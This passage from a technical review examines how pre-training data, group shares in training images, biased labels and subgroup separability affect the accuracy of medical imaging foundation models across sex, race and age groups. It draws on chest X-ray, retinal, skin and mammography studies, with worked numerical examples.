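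Someone with a fixed budget for labelling images can use this result by measuring the distances first, then focusing on the attributes with the largest ones. The result also counts against the usual explanation of unequal accuracy. If a group's accuracy barely changes when its share of the labelled images goes from none to all, its small share of those images cannot be the main reason for a large gap.

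An encoder can separate groups very clearly even when a group's share of the training images makes little difference. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained simple classifiers on the unchanged features of RAD-DINO. The classifiers predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.997 and race with about 0.88 to 0.89. An AUROC of 0.997 is possible only if the two sexes' features, taken together, hardly overlap, so ε is close to 1 and the theorem permits any change in accuracy. The RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 encoder probably records sex about as clearly. If so, the theorem cannot explain why balancing by sex did so little. A more plausible explanation is that the features that reveal a patient's sex are mostly not the ones the classifier uses to find disease. The average distance per feature may roughly indicate this,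 since it stays low when only a few features reveal sex.

Gupta and colleagues also compared classifiers that used different layers of the encoder. Those that used only the early layers carried the weakest information about race, yet had some of the largest differences in AUROC between groups. The latent separation hypothesis predicts how much a group's accuracy would change with its share of the training images, not the size of the gap between groups, so this result does not refute it. The result does mean that a large separation is not evidence of a large gap.

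The results of Alloula and colleagues have several other limits. They found that the balance of White and non-White patients does not matter, but because they divided every attribute into two groups, they did not test whether the number of Black or Asian patients does. Accuracy could fall a lot for a small group within "non-White" with little change in the average. The chest results cover one disease, with data from one hospital. The smallest group in the skin data had 60 images, too few to estimate distance reliably. Most of the effects were only a few percentage points between the two extremes, whereas published gaps in sensitivity on chest X-rays range from 6 to 28 points. This comparison is rough because the measures differ.

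All of these experiments also kept the total number of images fixed, so adding images of one group meant removing images of another. Adding images of a small group to an existing dataset avoids this trade-off, and under the scaling law it reduces both the own-sample term and the total-sample term. A model that compromises between groups could still become slightly worse for the majority.

The fine-tuning results also depend on pre-training. Before the experiments varied the mix of groups, the base models and the two foundation models had already trained on many X-rays, which presumably included both sexes and several races. An encoder that learned what disease looks like in a group during pre-training may need few labelled images of that group later. A group's share of the pre-training images, which these experiments held constant, could therefore have a large effect on error even when the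 slope in fine-tuning is near zero.

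## How the pre-training data reach the diagnosis

The mix of patients in unlabelled pre-training data can affect a later diagnosis only through the features the encoder learns, which depend on the task it is trained on. Most medical foundation models use one or more of three tasks: filling in hidden parts of an image, matching different crops of the same image, and matching images with their reports.

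### What an encoder learns without disease labels

The filling-in task is called masked modelling, or masked reconstruction. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a typical version on retinal photographs in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*. Software cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and hides 147 of them. The encoder turns the 49 visible patches into features, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the hidden pixels from these features. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the real photograph. To reduce it, the encoder has to learn regularities, such as how blood vessels branch. After pre-training, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

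Self-distillation trains an encoder by matching crops, using two copies of the encoder, a teacher and a student. In DINOv2, the version that Zhou and colleagues used, the teacher processes only large crops covering at least 32% of the photograph, while the student also processes small ones covering as little as 5%. Each copy sorts its crop among 131,072 categories that have no preset meaning, and training adjusts the student until its output agrees with the teacher's. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

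Image-report matching uses a contrastive loss, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, introduced for medical images. Software processes the training pairs in small sets called batches. For image *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, the loss is

loss(*i*) = −ln [ exp(*s*(*i*,*i*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*,*k*)/τ) ]

where *s*(*i*,*k*) is the similarity between the features of image *i* and those of report *k*, and the sum runs over all *N* reports. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability of picking the image's own report out of the *N* reports, as in a multiple-choice test. A second loss does the reverse, picking the right image for each report, and training minimises a weighted average of the two.

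The other reports in the batch determine how hard this test is. Suppose an old patient's X-ray shows fluid around the lungs and a calcified aorta, which is common in old age. The encoder can detect the calcified aorta but not the fluid. The X-ray's similarity is 0.8 to any report that mentions a calcified aorta and 0.3 to any other, and τ is 0.1.

| The other three patients in the batch | Similarity to own report | Similarity to the other reports | Probability of own report | Loss |
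|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three young | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 98% | 0.02 |
| One old, two young | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 | 50% | 0.70 |

In the first batch, the sign of age is enough to find the right report, so training barely changes the encoder. In the second, another old patient has a calcified aorta but no fluid, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by learning to detect the fluid.

### Where a skewed mix of patients enters the features

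An encoder can learn worse features for a small group when few of that group's patients appear in the same batch. If a group supplies 1.5% of the images and each batch holds 32, a patient from that group is the only one from it in the batch about 63% of the time. For a group that supplies 30%, this almost never happens. The encoder therefore gets less practice at telling sick and healthy members of the small group apart. Larger batches reduce the problem because they nearly always contain several patients from each group.

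Pre-training data can also affect the diagnosis through the average loss, in all three tasks. As in training with labels, an encoder can handle a small group's images badly without raising the average loss much. When pre-training uses reports, the features also depend on what doctors wrote about each group.

Some pre-training tasks may be more sensitive to imbalance than others. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) showed mathematically that several methods favour features that divide the images into clusters of roughly equal size. If the real categories are unequal, these methods may favour an irrelevant feature that splits the images evenly. The researchers tested this on everyday photographs by filling each batch with images from only two or eight of 1,000 categories, while using every photograph equally often overall.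 Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell by 11 to 18 percentage points for three methods that spread features apart within a batch, but by only 0.1 points for masked reconstruction. These batches were far more skewed than a random sample from a hospital archive would be, and the categories were objects, so the size of the effect on patient groups could be quite different.

A medical example involves hospitals instead of demographic groups. Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, pre-trained encoders on 5.2 million electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from the US, Brazil and China. They then trained classifiers on recordings from one Boston hospital and tested them elsewhere. In Shanghai, the AUROC for detecting weak pumping of the heart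 was 0.58 when the pre-training batches mixed recordings from different sources, compared with 0.97 when each batch came from a single source.

The likely reason is that an encoder can tell recordings in a mixed batch apart by their equipment, just as the encoder in the invented example used a sign of age. In their 2025 preprint, Khattak and colleagues plotted the features and found clusters that seemed to follow the recording devices more than the patients' demographics. Both versions of the experiment used the same recordings, so the make-up of the batches mattered separately from the make-up of the whole collection.

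### What later training can and cannot change

A linear probe can use only the information in the encoder's features. If the encoder produces identical features for a sick patient and a healthy one, every probe gives them the same score, however many labelled images the developer adds. A probe can still give no weight to a misleading feature, or more weight to a faint sign of disease. Fine-tuning the whole network can also create features that pre-training did not produce, if there are enough labelled images.

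Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, used photographs of celebrities to measure how much fine-tuning can undo bias from pre-training. They pre-trained one network to tell men from women and others on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned every layer on 1,024 images to recognise 11 attributes such as earrings. The gendered pre-training widened the gap in false positive rates between women and men for four attributes and made no difference to it for the other seven. Removing the extra gap took about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see. Changing the mix of men and women among the fine-tuning images also reduced the gap, often with almost no loss of accuracy.

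The results for medical models are less consistent. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, recommends fine-tuning on balanced, curated data. But *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) compared several chest models before and after fine-tuning and found that most performed less evenly across age and sex groups afterward. Only GLoRIA performed more evenly. A developer can also edit the features without changing the encoder. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could read from chest features, and the age gaps in underdiagnosis shrank.

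Early results on pre-training were encouraging. In *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification* (2021), self-supervised pre-training (training without labels) improved accuracy on rare skin types much more than labelled pre-training did. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) also found more even accuracy across groups, and described the pre-training method as an unlikely cause of the remaining gaps. Both comparisons were exploratory.

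### An early warning from a chest model

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a more worrying result for a chest X-ray model that Google researchers developed. Unusually, the model's pre-training used labels. After a first stage on everyday photographs, the developers trained it to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using labels that software had extracted from reports. More than 700,000 of the roughly 800,000 X-rays came from India, and the rest came from the US. Outside researchers could obtain the model's features but not its encoder, so they could not fine-tune it.

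Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on these features, using 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, and compared them with a DenseNet-121 with all layers fine-tuned on the same X-rays. They set one threshold per model to give an overall false positive rate (FPR) of 20%, and resampled the test images to even out race, age and disease rates. The table gives Youden's *J* (sensitivity minus FPR) for the DenseNet and the simplest classifier.

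| | White | Asian | Black | Women | Men | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, DenseNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.566 |
| Pleural effusion, foundation model | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.498 |
| No finding, DenseNet | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.598 |
| No finding, foundation model | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.590 |

They reported each group's result relative to the mean of the five groups. For pleural effusion, the foundation model's *J* for Black patients was 0.44, 11.6% below its mean of 0.498. Across the three classifiers, *J* was 10.7% to 11.6% below the mean for Black patients on pleural effusion and 6.8% to 7.8% below it for women on "no finding". The same calculation for the DenseNet gives gaps of about 4.6% for Black patients and 3.0% for women. These percentages are relative differences in *J*, not percentage points of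 sensitivity.

The foundation model's features also differed more between groups than the DenseNet's did. Glocker and colleagues compared race and sex groups along the three directions in which the features varied most, and found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for the DenseNet.

Glocker and colleagues mention the Indian majority in the pre-training data as a possible contributor to the racial gap. The comparison cannot isolate its effect, because the two models also differed in architecture, pre-training task and whether the encoder could adapt to CheXpert. They suggest that the frozen encoder may explain part of the difference. The choice of threshold also affects the comparison. On pleural effusion, the AUROC for Black patients was 3 points below that for White patients with the foundation model and 2 points below with the DenseNet,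 a much smaller difference between the models than the one in *J*.

### Two retinal models from London and Shanghai

Zhou and colleagues compared two collections of retinal photographs as pre-training data, keeping the architecture, training procedure and labelled data the same. One collection came from patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and the other came from a community diabetes programme in Shanghai. The image counts by age in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

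| | London | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 904,170 | 904,170 |
| Mean age | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Under 40 | 1.5% (about 13,600) | 27.9% (about 252,000) |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% (about 422,000) | 68.5% (about 619,000) |
| Over 70 | 51.8% (about 468,000) | 3.6% (about 33,000) |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 45.9% White, 18.7% Asian, 9.2% Black, the rest mixed, other or not reported | All Chinese |
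| Diabetic retinopathy | 8.71% | 1.4% |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 3.02% | 0.08% |

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels, and diabetic macular oedema is swelling at the retina's centre. Zhou and colleagues pre-trained two models on each collection, one with masked reconstruction and the other with DINOv2. They then adapted each of the four models with a linear probe and with full fine-tuning.

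Overall accuracy depended little on where the pre-training photographs came from. The London and Shanghai models did not differ significantly in 39 of 48 comparisons on data from the two sites and six public datasets. They did not differ significantly on any of the Shanghai tasks. On the London tasks, the London model was better only at predicting strokes, which depends on subtler signs in the retina than diagnosing diabetic eye disease does.

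Zhou and colleagues compared the models across age groups using 10,014 London photographs and two tasks, detecting diabetic retinopathy and macular oedema. The Shanghai model did consistently better than the London model on patients under 40 and worse on those over 70, while the two were about equal on patients in between. In detecting retinopathy with a linear probe, the Shanghai model's AUROC was 0.073 higher for the youngest group and 0.047 lower for the oldest. Replacing the London pre-training data with the Shanghai data therefore shifted the AUROC gap between these two groups by 0.12 in favour of the young.

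These figures compare two models within each age group. They do not show how large the gap between young and old was in either model, or which age group received more accurate diagnoses.

There was no such pattern for sex or ethnicity. Individual differences between the models could be large, but they did not follow the make-up of the pre-training data. In one comparison, the Shanghai model's AUROC for macular oedema in White patients was 0.111 higher than the London model's, although its pre-training data included no White patients. In another, the London model did better on Asian patients. The Shanghai model sometimes did better on women, although women supplied a smaller share of its photographs.

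A difference of 0.111 in the unexpected direction also calls for caution about the age figures. The significance tests compared five fine-tuning runs per model on the same test photographs. They therefore measured variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the limited number of patients in each group or from pre-training each model only once. The consistency of the age result across tasks and methods is better evidence than any single *p*-value.

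Zhou and colleagues explain the contrast by how much each attribute changes the image. The branching of arteries and veins differed significantly between age groups, even among Asian women alone. The features also clustered by age, only partly by ethnicity, and not by sex. This explanation resembles the latent separation hypothesis, applied to pre-training instead of fine-tuning. The evidence is indirect, since it relies partly on judging clusters by eye in a two-dimensional plot. One measure of vein branching also differed between the sexes without producing a consistent gap.

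They also tried to repair the London model by adding synthetic photographs of young eyes. They trained an image generator on 200,000 Shanghai photographs of people under 40 and used it to make 300,000 new ones. These replaced about a third of the London photographs, so the total stayed at 904,170 and the share of young eyes rose from 1.5% to roughly 34%. After pre-training with DINOv2 on this mixture, the model detected retinopathy significantly better in young patients, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning, while its overall performance stayed about the same. By contrast, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* found that pre-training on synthetic chest X-rays helped nearly every group but hardly changed the gap between groups on data from the same hospital.

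### Is it really age?

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that unlabelled pre-training data can shift accuracy between groups. Both models had the same labelled examples and test photographs, so the difference has to come from pre-training. The difference also appeared with masked reconstruction, the task that Assran and colleagues found least sensitive to skewed batches. But the two collections differ in much more than age, so the result does not establish that the age mix was responsible.

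Differences in cameras are the easiest alternative explanation to assess. London used Topcon and Zeiss cameras, and Shanghai used two other types of Topcon camera. All the test photographs in the age comparison came from London, so familiarity with the equipment should have favoured the London model at every age. Camera differences therefore cannot easily explain why the Shanghai model did better on younger patients, unless London photographed those patients with different cameras. Similarly, any other difference between the collections that affects all ages equally could make one model better overall, but would not make one better on younger patients and the other better on older patients.

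Disease rates and recruitment are harder to rule out, because they can differ by age. A person under 40 who attends an eye hospital usually has an eye problem, while most young people in a community programme have healthy eyes. The Shanghai model may have benefited from about 250,000 mostly healthy young retinas, which show normal variation at that age. If so, adding 250,000 young hospital patients to the London data might help less. The health of a pre-training population can also matter by itself. Khattak and colleagues pre-trained encoders on one source at a time. Features from the encoders trained on data from two American hospitals, whose patients were sicker, predicted sex better (AUROC 0.942) than those from healthier populations in Brazil (0.934) and Shanghai (0.924).

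The London photographs came from a pool of 353,157 patients and the Shanghai ones from 79,284 participants, so each Shanghai participant contributed at least 11 photographs on average. Images of the same eye over several years add less variety than images of different eyes.

The synthetic images do not establish whether age explains the improvement, because the generator was trained on photographs of young people in Shanghai. Its images probably reflected those people's ethnicity and good health, and the cameras used, as well as their age. A useful control would add the same number of synthetic photographs modelled on older Shanghai participants. If the London model then improved just as much on young patients, age would not explain the improvement.

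A cleaner design would draw several pre-training sets from one hospital, with the same cameras and disease rates, and vary only the patients' ages. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for race in chest X-rays in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They pre-trained encoders on natural and race-balanced samples from one hospital, and balancing hardly changed the gaps.

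## Unequal labels and demographic signals in images

A model can diagnose one group less accurately than another even if its training data contains equally many images from both. Suppose an archive has X-rays of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with pneumonia, but doctors overlooked the disease in 250 of the women and recorded their X-rays as normal. A model trained on these records learns to treat some signs of pneumonia in women as normal. Adding more X-rays labeled by the same doctors would not help, because the proportion of errors would be the same.

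### Three links between group and diagnosis

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, use causal diagrams to describe how a dataset can link a patient's group to the diagnosis. A disease causes visible signs in the image. It also leads to a label, which may come from a doctor, a laboratory test or software. The patient's group causes other visible features, such as the shape of the chest. By their definition, a dataset is unbiased if these group features add nothing to the prediction of the label beyond what the disease signs already provide:

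P(label | disease signs, group features) = P(label | disease signs)

Three kinds of disparity between groups can break this equality. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group's images. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups. In an annotation disparity, doctors or software label similar images differently depending on the group.

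Such a link is sometimes medically useful. As a rough test, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link would still exist if the hospital where the model will be used were unbiased. The table gives their examples.

| Disparity | Link that a model should use | Link that a model should not use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so age helps in reading a brain scan | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common skin cancer appears to be in each racial group |
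| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later, so disease looks more advanced there |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when deciding between osteoporosis and similar diseases | Software extracts labels from reports in two languages and makes more mistakes in one of them |

These examples are illustrations, and the paper does not estimate the size of any effect. Its main point is that the two examples in each row can produce the same statistical pattern. A developer therefore cannot tell from the dataset alone whether a model should use the link, and has to know how the data came about.

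The remedy also depends on the type of disparity. Resampling can in principle correct an unwanted prevalence disparity. For unwanted presentation disparities, Jones and colleagues doubt that anything short of better data works in general. For annotation disparities, they suggest relabelling the images by one consistent standard. A presentation disparity can also make a disease harder to see in one group, in which case an accuracy gap does not show that anything went wrong in training.

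Jones and colleagues treat a shortage of images from one group as a training problem, not as one of the three disparities, since a model can do worse on a small group even when the dataset is unbiased by their definition. More images reduce that kind of error, but a model that fits a biased dataset perfectly reproduces its bias in full.

### Race in medical images

A diagnostic model receives only the image, so it can treat groups differently only if the image contains some sign of the group. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from scans. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Chest X-ray models remained accurate on images from other hospitals.

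The researchers could not find out which features the networks relied on. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and disease labels with at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still recognised race in X-rays that had been filtered until radiologists could not tell that they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks could predict race from one-ninth of an image nearly as well as from the whole.

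The finding does not extend to every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could accurately predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but not race. Their limited success in predicting race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that images contain information about race, but this does not show that diagnostic models use it. They write that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance", and note that they did not establish any new gaps in performance. Yet they also conclude, from racial gaps found in earlier studies, that models appear to use race to produce different results. This inference is weak because the gaps could have other causes.

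A model carries information about race if a classifier can recover race from the model's features. It uses that information if changing only the race-related features of an image would change the model's disease score. When a conventional network is trained on disease labels, relying on group features lowers the training loss only if those features help predict the labels, as they do under any of the three disparities. A foundation model's encoder usually learns without disease labels, so it can carry group information whether or not the labels are biased.

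One way to test whether a model uses demographic information is to remove that information and see whether the model's diagnoses change. Askari and Golnari found smaller age gaps after doing this, which suggests that their classifiers had been using some of the age information. However, the procedure may also have removed signs of disease that tend to accompany old age. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that removing demographic information by making features identical across groups can create new error gaps when disease rates differ.

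### Who is harmed by biased labels

Whether biased labels harm one group or everyone depends on group separability, which is how accurately a classifier can predict a patient's group from the image. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derive this from a basic rule of probability. For an image *x*, a label *y* and groups *a*,

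*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σₐ *p*(*y*|*x*,*a*) *p*(*a*|*x*)

The left side is the probability that an image like this one has the label *y*, which is what training tries to estimate. It is an average of the probabilities within each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. If the image reveals the group, one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that if the image contains no sign of the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the data. The model then has to apply the same average rule to everyone.

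Suppose the labels are correct in group A, but a random 25% of the sick patients in group B are labelled healthy. If the true probability of disease for some image is *q*, the training labels imply *q* in group A and 0.75*q* in group B. The sum becomes

*q* × *p*(A|*x*) + 0.75*q* × *p*(B|*x*) = *q* × (1 − 0.25 × *p*(B|*x*))

Now suppose that, of every 100 sick patients in each group, 70 have clear signs of disease (*q* = 0.90), 20 have faint signs (*q* = 0.65) and 10 have very faint signs (*q* = 0.55). The model classifies an image as positive if its score is at least 0.5.

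| | Clear | Faint | Very faint | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, either group | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 100% |
| Group visible in the image: A | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 100% |
| Group visible in the image: B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Group not visible, B has half the images: A and B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 90% |
| Group not visible, B has a tenth of the images: A and B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 100% |

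When the image reveals the patient's group, the model misses 30 of the 100 sick patients in group B and none in group A. When the image doesn't reveal the group and the groups are the same size, the model misses 10 in each. Comparing the groups would then show no gap, even though biased labels have caused 20 missed diagnoses. If the image doesn't reveal the group and group B is small, the correct labels from group A outweigh the wrong ones from group B, and the model misses no sick patients in either group.

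These sensitivities assume that the test labels are correct. Mislabelling in hospitals is unlikely to be random, because doctors probably overlook faint disease more often than clear disease. Suppose that the 25 mislabelled patients in group B all had faint or very faint signs, and that the same doctors labelled the test data. They would label only 75 of every 100 sick patients in group B as sick. A model that found only the 70 clear cases would then appear to have a sensitivity of 93%, although its true sensitivity was 70%.

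### Adding label errors on purpose

Jones and colleagues tested the prediction by altering labels in five datasets of chest, skin and retinal images, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute. For each combination, they relabelled a random 25% of the diseased images in one group as healthy. They then trained ten conventional networks (ResNet-18) on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, and tested all of them on the original labels. The last column of the table shows the share of all images with an altered label, calculated from the published group sizes and disease rates.

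| Dataset | Group with altered labels | Separability (AUROC) | Altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retina) | Women | 0.642 | 3.1% |
| HAM10000 (skin) | Women | 0.723 | 1.3% |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 60 and over | 0.803 | 1.9% |
| PAPILA (retina) | 60 and over | 0.812 | 4.5% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | Skin types IV–VI | 0.891 | 0.8% |
| CheXpert (chest) | 60 and over | 0.920 | 14.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest) | 60 and over | 0.930 | 12.2% |
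| CheXpert (chest) | Non-White | 0.936 | 5.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest) | Non-White | 0.951 | 3.5% |
| CheXpert (chest) | Women | 0.980 | 9.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest) | Women | 0.986 | 7.8% |

Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with a separability below 0.9. Above that level, the group with altered labels lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy for men also fell significantly. Jones and colleagues think that the network learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with fewer useful examples of men.

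The results fit the theory, but the combinations differ in more than separability. All six with a separability above 0.9 use chest X-rays, and most of those have far more altered labels than the others, because most of the chest images show disease. The measure of harm also depends on how common the disease is. Missing an extra quarter of a group's diseased images would lower accuracy by about 23 percentage points for women in CheXpert, but by less than 3 points for skin types IV to VI in Fitzpatrick17k. In PAPILA, which has only 420 images, even a fairly large effect could be statistically insignificant. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with other proportions of altered labels and found mostly the same ordering of datasets, but the datasets' disease rates still differed.

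They also tested how much group information the networks had learned, by freezing each one and retraining its last layer to predict the group. In networks trained on altered labels, these predictions were better for groups that were easier to identify from the images. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association between the two. Biased labels therefore seem to make a network learn group features that would otherwise be less useful. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in networks that outline objects, where biased outlines for one group made the groups easier to tell apart in the encoder's features.

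### Group size and thresholds in mammograms

A mammography experiment avoids most of these problems by comparing separable and inseparable groups within a single dataset. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell dense breast tissue from non-dense tissue in about 192,000 images. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly (AUROC 1.00). They also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which a network could identify only at chance level (0.50).

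In one group at a time, the researchers relabelled as non-dense the images of 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. They then chose the decision threshold that gave an overall false positive rate (FPR) of 10% on a validation set, a separate set of images used for tuning a model. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels altered in the same way as the training labels. The table gives the sensitivity in the affected group, measured against correct labels.

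| Group with altered labels | Share of images | No altered labels | Altered training labels only | Altered training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

With correct validation labels, the small separable groups lost the most sensitivity. Altering about 0.4% of all labels, all on Fujifilm images, lowered sensitivity for Fujifilm by 17 points and hardly changed it for the other manufacturers. Altering about 4.5% of all labels, in a random third of the images, lowered sensitivity by less than one point. Roughly 13 times as many errors lowered sensitivity much less when the network could not distinguish the affected group from the other images. This is stronger evidence for the role of separability than the comparison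 across datasets, because the task, images and disease rates were nearly the same.

The network performed poorly on Fujifilm images because it learned to give the dense ones lower scores, while the threshold depended mainly on the far more numerous Hologic images. When the Hologic labels were biased instead, dense images from all manufacturers received lower scores, and a threshold chosen with correct labels was therefore lower too. Sensitivity stayed high, but the false positive rate for GE images rose from 17% to 23%.

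Biased validation labels removed this protection. If a validation set had 1,000 dense and 1,000 non-dense Hologic images, and 270 of the dense ones were relabelled as non-dense (about the proportion in the experiment), 1,270 images would be labelled non-dense. A threshold that detects 90% of dense images and has a true FPR of 10% would flag 100 of the truly non-dense images and about 243 of the relabelled ones, giving an apparent FPR of 343 out of 1,270, or 27%. To bring this down to 10%, the developer has to raise the threshold until the network misses many dense images, which is how the sensitivity for Hologic fell to 0.518. In the random groups, the same mistake lowered sensitivity by eight or nine points in all three groups, so a comparison between them would again have shown no difference.

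The same thing could happen if a hospital sets a model's threshold using its own records and those records omit many diagnoses. But the effect could be quite different in size for demographic groups. Scanner manufacturers are easier to identify than most patient groups, and Stanley and colleagues tested only one rate of mislabelling, in one direction.

### Labels that software extracts from reports

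The experiments show what effects biased labels can have, but they don't measure how biased the labels in real archives are. One possible source of bias is the software that extracted most of the large chest archives' labels from radiology reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from MIMIC-CXR. The report included a request to evaluate the patient "for pneumonia" and concluded that there was no sign of it, but the software labelled the X-ray as showing pneumonia. The software also usually assigns one set of labels to a whole examination, so an image can receive a label for something visible only in another view.

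If label errors are equally common in all groups, they lower accuracy without favouring anyone. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested this in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) by having a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of these labels were correct. They were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but with about 400 reports from each ethnic group, the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

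Part of the age difference may reflect how common disease is in each age group. Suppose the software labels 90% of normal reports and 20% of abnormal reports as "no finding", whatever the patient's age. Then 87% of "no finding" labels are correct in a group where 60% of reports are normal, but only 53% are correct in a group where 20% are normal. A sick patient has a 20% chance of being labelled healthy in both groups, so there would be no annotation disparity. In MIMIC-CXR, the software assigned "no finding" to 63% of images from the youngest adults and 23% of those from patients over 80.

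Counting all errors gives better evidence of an age difference than checking a single label. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared four tools with the judgement of three radiologists on 14 labels per report. The tools were 83% to 94% accurate overall. This is consistent with the much lower figure for "no finding", because that label is wrong if the software misses even one disease. Three of the tools, including CheXpert's, made the most errors on patients over 80, with an average error rate of 15.8%. GPT-4, a language model, made the most errors on patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. Older patients tend to have more diseases, and longer reports leave more room for mistakes.

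Zhang and colleagues note that their diagnostic models also did worst on the oldest patients, and suggest that the labels may be partly responsible. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* found that models more often classified sick patients as healthy when the patients were young, except in the NIH archive. The labels are a less likely explanation for this, because extraction errors are most common in old patients.

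For race and sex, there is little evidence that extraction errors explain the gaps. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) also found that uncertain labels in CheXpert were not disproportionately common in any group, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps. Uncertain labels are a poor measure of error, though, because a radiologist who overlooks a disease has no reason to hedge. The two audits of labelling software also could not detect diseases that radiologists had missed in the images, because they compared the labels with the text of the reports.

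## Missed disease by sex, race and age in chest imaging models

The best-known evidence that chest X-ray models miss disease unequally comes from conventional networks. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH archive and a 707,626-image combination of all three. They compared the networks' errors by sex and age and, in MIMIC-CXR, by race and health insurance. They used Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, as a rough sign of poverty.

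The main measure was the false positive rate for "no finding", the share of sick patients whom a network classified as healthy. This error is more dangerous than predicting the wrong disease. Suppose a hospital uses the model for triage, to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first. If the model predicts "no finding" for a woman with pneumonia, her X-ray goes to the back of the queue. If it predicts a different disease, a doctor still reads the X-ray soon and can correct the mistake.

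In MIMIC-CXR, the networks misclassified sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid. Patients in two of these groups, such as Black women, often had even higher underdiagnosis rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH archive, the most underdiagnosed groups were men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are cautious about the NIH result because the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and because the NIH hospital admits people whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

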